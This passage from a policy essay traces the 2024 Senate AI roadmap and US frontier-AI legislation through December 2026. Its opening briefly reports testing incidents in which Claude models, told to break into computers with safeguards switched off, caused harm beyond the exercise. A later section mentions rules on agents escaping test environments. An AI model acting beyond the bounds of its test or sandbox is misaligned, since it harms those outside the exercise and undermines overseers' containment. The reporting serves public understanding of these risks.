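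None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The testers had told the Claude models to break into computers, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. But the incidents show that Zvi's warning about release came true in a little over two years.

The incidents also show that two of his concerns conflict. To measure everything their models could do, both companies had switched off safeguards that they put on released models. That is a sensible remedy for weak elicitation, but it made the models more dangerous during testing than the released versions would have been. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The senators list "sandboxes and testbeds" among the things for committees to support, which could have been a starting point for rules on how companies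 contain models during testing. Without such rules, a law requiring more thorough testing before release could have made incidents like these more likely.

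## Was the roadmap a win for people worried about catastrophic risk?

Zvi thought the roadmap was close to a win because most of the policies he wanted were in it somewhere. Other readers decided that people who shared his worries had lost, or that nobody had gained anything.

Cowen argued that the roadmap was a defeat for them in a Bloomberg column, quoted at length in his Marginal Revolution post *The death of the AI safety movement?* He thought the movement had probably peaked in March 2023, when many AI specialists signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI development and nothing came of it. Schumer's group now wanted heavy federal support for AI research and an American lead over China. Cowen concluded that lawmakers would rather face the risks of American AI than face Chinese AI without an American counterweight. He expected safety work to continue, but not as an influential movement.

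The balance of the roadmap supports him, since the senators named a sum for research but attached no bill or deadline to safety testing. Zvi replied that enthusiasm for innovation was to be expected in such a document, and that the safety concerns were "very much here" without the "magic words".

By Zvi's account, Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, was pleased that the roadmap left out "existential risk lunacy" and included nothing against open-source AI. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, Thierer also noted that the senators had largely avoided a broad AI agency, mandatory licensing and mandatory audits. Zvi thought Thierer had overlooked how export controls or classification would affect open-source AI.

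Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, another free-market group, did notice the roadmap's attention to catastrophic risk. He liked much of the roadmap but objected to new export control powers and to secrecy rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons, which he saw as responses to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". His objection is good evidence for Zvi's reading, since he did not want to find those ideas in the roadmap.

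Groups that campaign on catastrophic risk were split on the roadmap. In the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe complained that "the roadmap has no destination". The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause petition, was more positive. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, its president, Tegmark (2024), was glad that the senators recognized the risks from AGI but wanted regulation urgently. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), which lobbies for AI safeguards, called the roadmap's breadth "an impressive achievement" and asked Congress to build on it with legislation.

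Zvi missed most of the reaction to the roadmap, writing that only five people or outlets had said much about it. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected 20 statements, including Mittelsteadt's, and most were hostile. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the senators merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about discrimination. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. These critics thought industry had won and that people already harmed by AI had received almost nothing. Their disappointment fits poorly with Zvi's warning that companies should fear the proposals on everyday harms.

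### Does asking for a study help?

Commentators reacted differently to the senators' request for a framework on when to require tests before release. Zvi put it first in his list of safety proposals. The libertarian magazine Reason was relieved that the senators had stopped short of requiring government safety checks, which it called the more sensible course in *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*. Green-Lowe saw senators urging Congress yet again to "analyze" risks.

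All three described the text correctly, but they disagreed about whether a policy becomes more likely to pass once Senate leaders ask committees to study it.

The roadmap may have been a win, because a request from the majority leader and two Republicans can make an unfamiliar idea respectable and give committee staff a reason to work on it. If an accident later creates demand for a law, someone may already have a draft. GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer’s light-touch plan for AI* reports that Danny Hague of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected nothing comprehensive in 2024 but said existing agencies and committees could act quickly.

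But study can also replace action. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the forums "a stalling tactic". Green-Lowe argued that the need for more information had been obvious a year earlier. His group had already published a model bill to create an office that would collect information on dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene.

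### How the 2024 bills failed

One of the first tests was the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill by Young and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee. It would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. The Biden administration had set up the institute inside NIST to test advanced models, and a later administration could change or close it unless Congress established it in law. In the roadmap, the senators had asked for money for the institute.

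Supporters hoped to attach this and other AI bills to legislation that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. Axios reported in December 2024 that a few Republican holdouts had blocked that plan, including Ted Cruz of Texas, who was about to take over the Commerce Committee. The bill had broad support in both parties and in industry. Cruz saw it and similar bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In committee, he had tried to replace its text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order on AI and anything like it, but no other senator supported him.

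Schumer said he and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but Senate Republicans abandoned more than a year of work after winning the election. His account fits what happened to the bill, but it leaves out that the Commerce Committee had rescheduled its session on AI bills several times while Schumer's party controlled the Senate.

The roadmap had asked committees to support "commercial AI auditing standards". The Commerce Committee did approve the VET Act, Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper's bill on outside audits of AI, but it also stalled and didn't become law.

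Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, blame the process as well as the Republicans. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that private forums left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. Public hearings might have made it harder for a few senators to object. But they probably wouldn't have changed Cruz's mind, since he objected to the kind of regulation Democrats wanted.

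### What happened to the safety proposals

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it industry's contact point for voluntary testing, focused on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2026 Young and Cantwell tried again with a bill to establish the center in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

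Testing AI models before release has advanced further in practice than in law. By December 2026, the Trump administration was in effect approving advanced models before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. No federal statute required either step, so a president could drop them. In the roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group had asked the executive branch for timely updates on its AI activities, but in September 2026 Schumer was still asking for a classified briefing on how officials tested powerful models, the local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

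The senators had wanted committees to consider export controls on AI models, and the government briefly adopted some. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, days before companies had to comply.

Controls on chips have more political support. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, before the roadmap. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. This is similar to the on-chip mechanisms the senators had wanted to investigate. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described this as the first policy response to a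 scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia, with lawmakers asking how the company's chips had reached China.

Zvi was most surprised by the proposal to classify dangerous models the way the government classifies nuclear secrets, and that proposal has made the least visible progress. The main bills in December 2026 would let officials block a model's release instead. A block would stop a developer from publishing the weights, but it wouldn't by itself make the model a state secret or require staff to have security clearances.

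The United States has a mixed record on international AI agreements. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in September 2024, but five months later, under Trump, the country refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Hickok and Rotenberg expect the treaty to enter into force in 2027. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas the senators had proposed joint research institutes.

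### The states went first

The first binding American rules aimed at frontier models came from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener, who also sponsored SB 1047, sponsored the bill.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

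### The Senate talks of 2026

In September 2026 a federal law suddenly looked possible. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within days. Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

The negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relayed these terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides. The negotiators disagreed over who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work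 with government experts. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

A coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to ask for mandatory government standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

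The main talks had stopped by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that he was frustrated. He said that without a bipartisan agreement, the committee couldn't take up the bill until after the November election.

Cantwell, who wasn't part of those talks, published her own six-point framework on 7 October. NIST would set standards for frontier models, covering dangers such as loss of control and AI agents that escape a test environment. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to report safety incidents. An aide to her committee said the penalties were still to be worked out, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework went well beyond the voluntary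 standards in the bill she and Young proposed earlier that year.

### Where Congress stood in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Schumer could then become majority leader again, but Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is running against him, and AI has become an issue in the contest.

In a letter to the two candidates published on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper asked the next leader for a plan on day one, including outside evaluation of models, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also proposed a Senate select committee on AI with real power and resources, as Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had in September. Van Hollen answered with a plan for a joint committee and mandatory independent evaluations, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Neither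 committee exists yet.

Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee could "complement" existing committees, the same word Schumer's group had used to describe itself. Unlike the group's forums, a select committee could hold public hearings and, if the Senate allowed it, issue subpoenas.

Hashim and colleagues compared three bills on frontier AI in early December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

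| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | A developer needs approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

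The SAFE AI Act addresses one of the gaps Zvi found in the roadmap. Evaluators would test a model both before its developer used it internally and before release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work. But most of these powers wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. That matters because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have at most 56 seats by Hickenlooper's count. Trump could also veto anything that passed.

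The annual defense bill was nearer to becoming law. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three bills on chip exports be added to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg for the timing of the package. One of the three would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's approval was the last one needed. In 2024 a few holdouts had kept AI bills out of must-pass legislation by refusing the same kind of consent.

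The restrictions closest to passing also help the US compete with China, so a senator could support them without worrying about catastrophic risk. This favours Cowen's reading more than Zvi's.

### How much of this came from the roadmap?

The clearest link to the roadmap is Young, one of the four senators behind it, who kept trying to establish the testing institute in law. But the roadmap probably wasn't the cause, because he and Cantwell had introduced their first bill before it came out. Cantwell's reliance on NIST and the negotiators' focus on the most capable models also resemble the roadmap, but NIST already did this work, and many people had recommended rules based on capabilities.

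The people demanding action in autumn 2026 mostly pointed to recent events. In its letter, the coalition cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents with AI agents. Van Hollen cited cyber disruptions. The Commerce Department acted on chips after the Nvidia scandal. Voters had also grown more worried. In NBC News exit polls, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though the question mixed fear of AI with anger about local building projects.

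Cruz's change of position is the strongest evidence that events mattered more than the roadmap. In 2024 he helped block a widely supported bill on voluntary testing. Two years later he was negotiating over a power to stop companies from releasing models. The roadmap had been available to him throughout, but the incidents and public alarm were new.

The content of the new bills supports the same conclusion. In 2024 Thierer was glad that the senators had avoided a new agency, licensing and mandatory audits. All three ideas were in serious federal proposals by the end of 2026, even though the roadmap had left them out.

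Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, hoped in 2024 that the forums had left senators better informed. The forums may have helped some senators understand the 2026 incidents faster, though there is no direct evidence of this.

The roadmap was at most a small win for people worried about catastrophic risk. It showed that both parties would endorse studying the policies these people wanted, but it did little to get those policies adopted. There is also little evidence that it was a loss. Congress passed no major AI law between the group's first briefings in the summer of 2023 and the roadmap, so Kak and Myers West had some reason to suspect stalling. But committees were free to write bills throughout, and the bills that came closest to passing in 2024 failed because a few senators opposed them.
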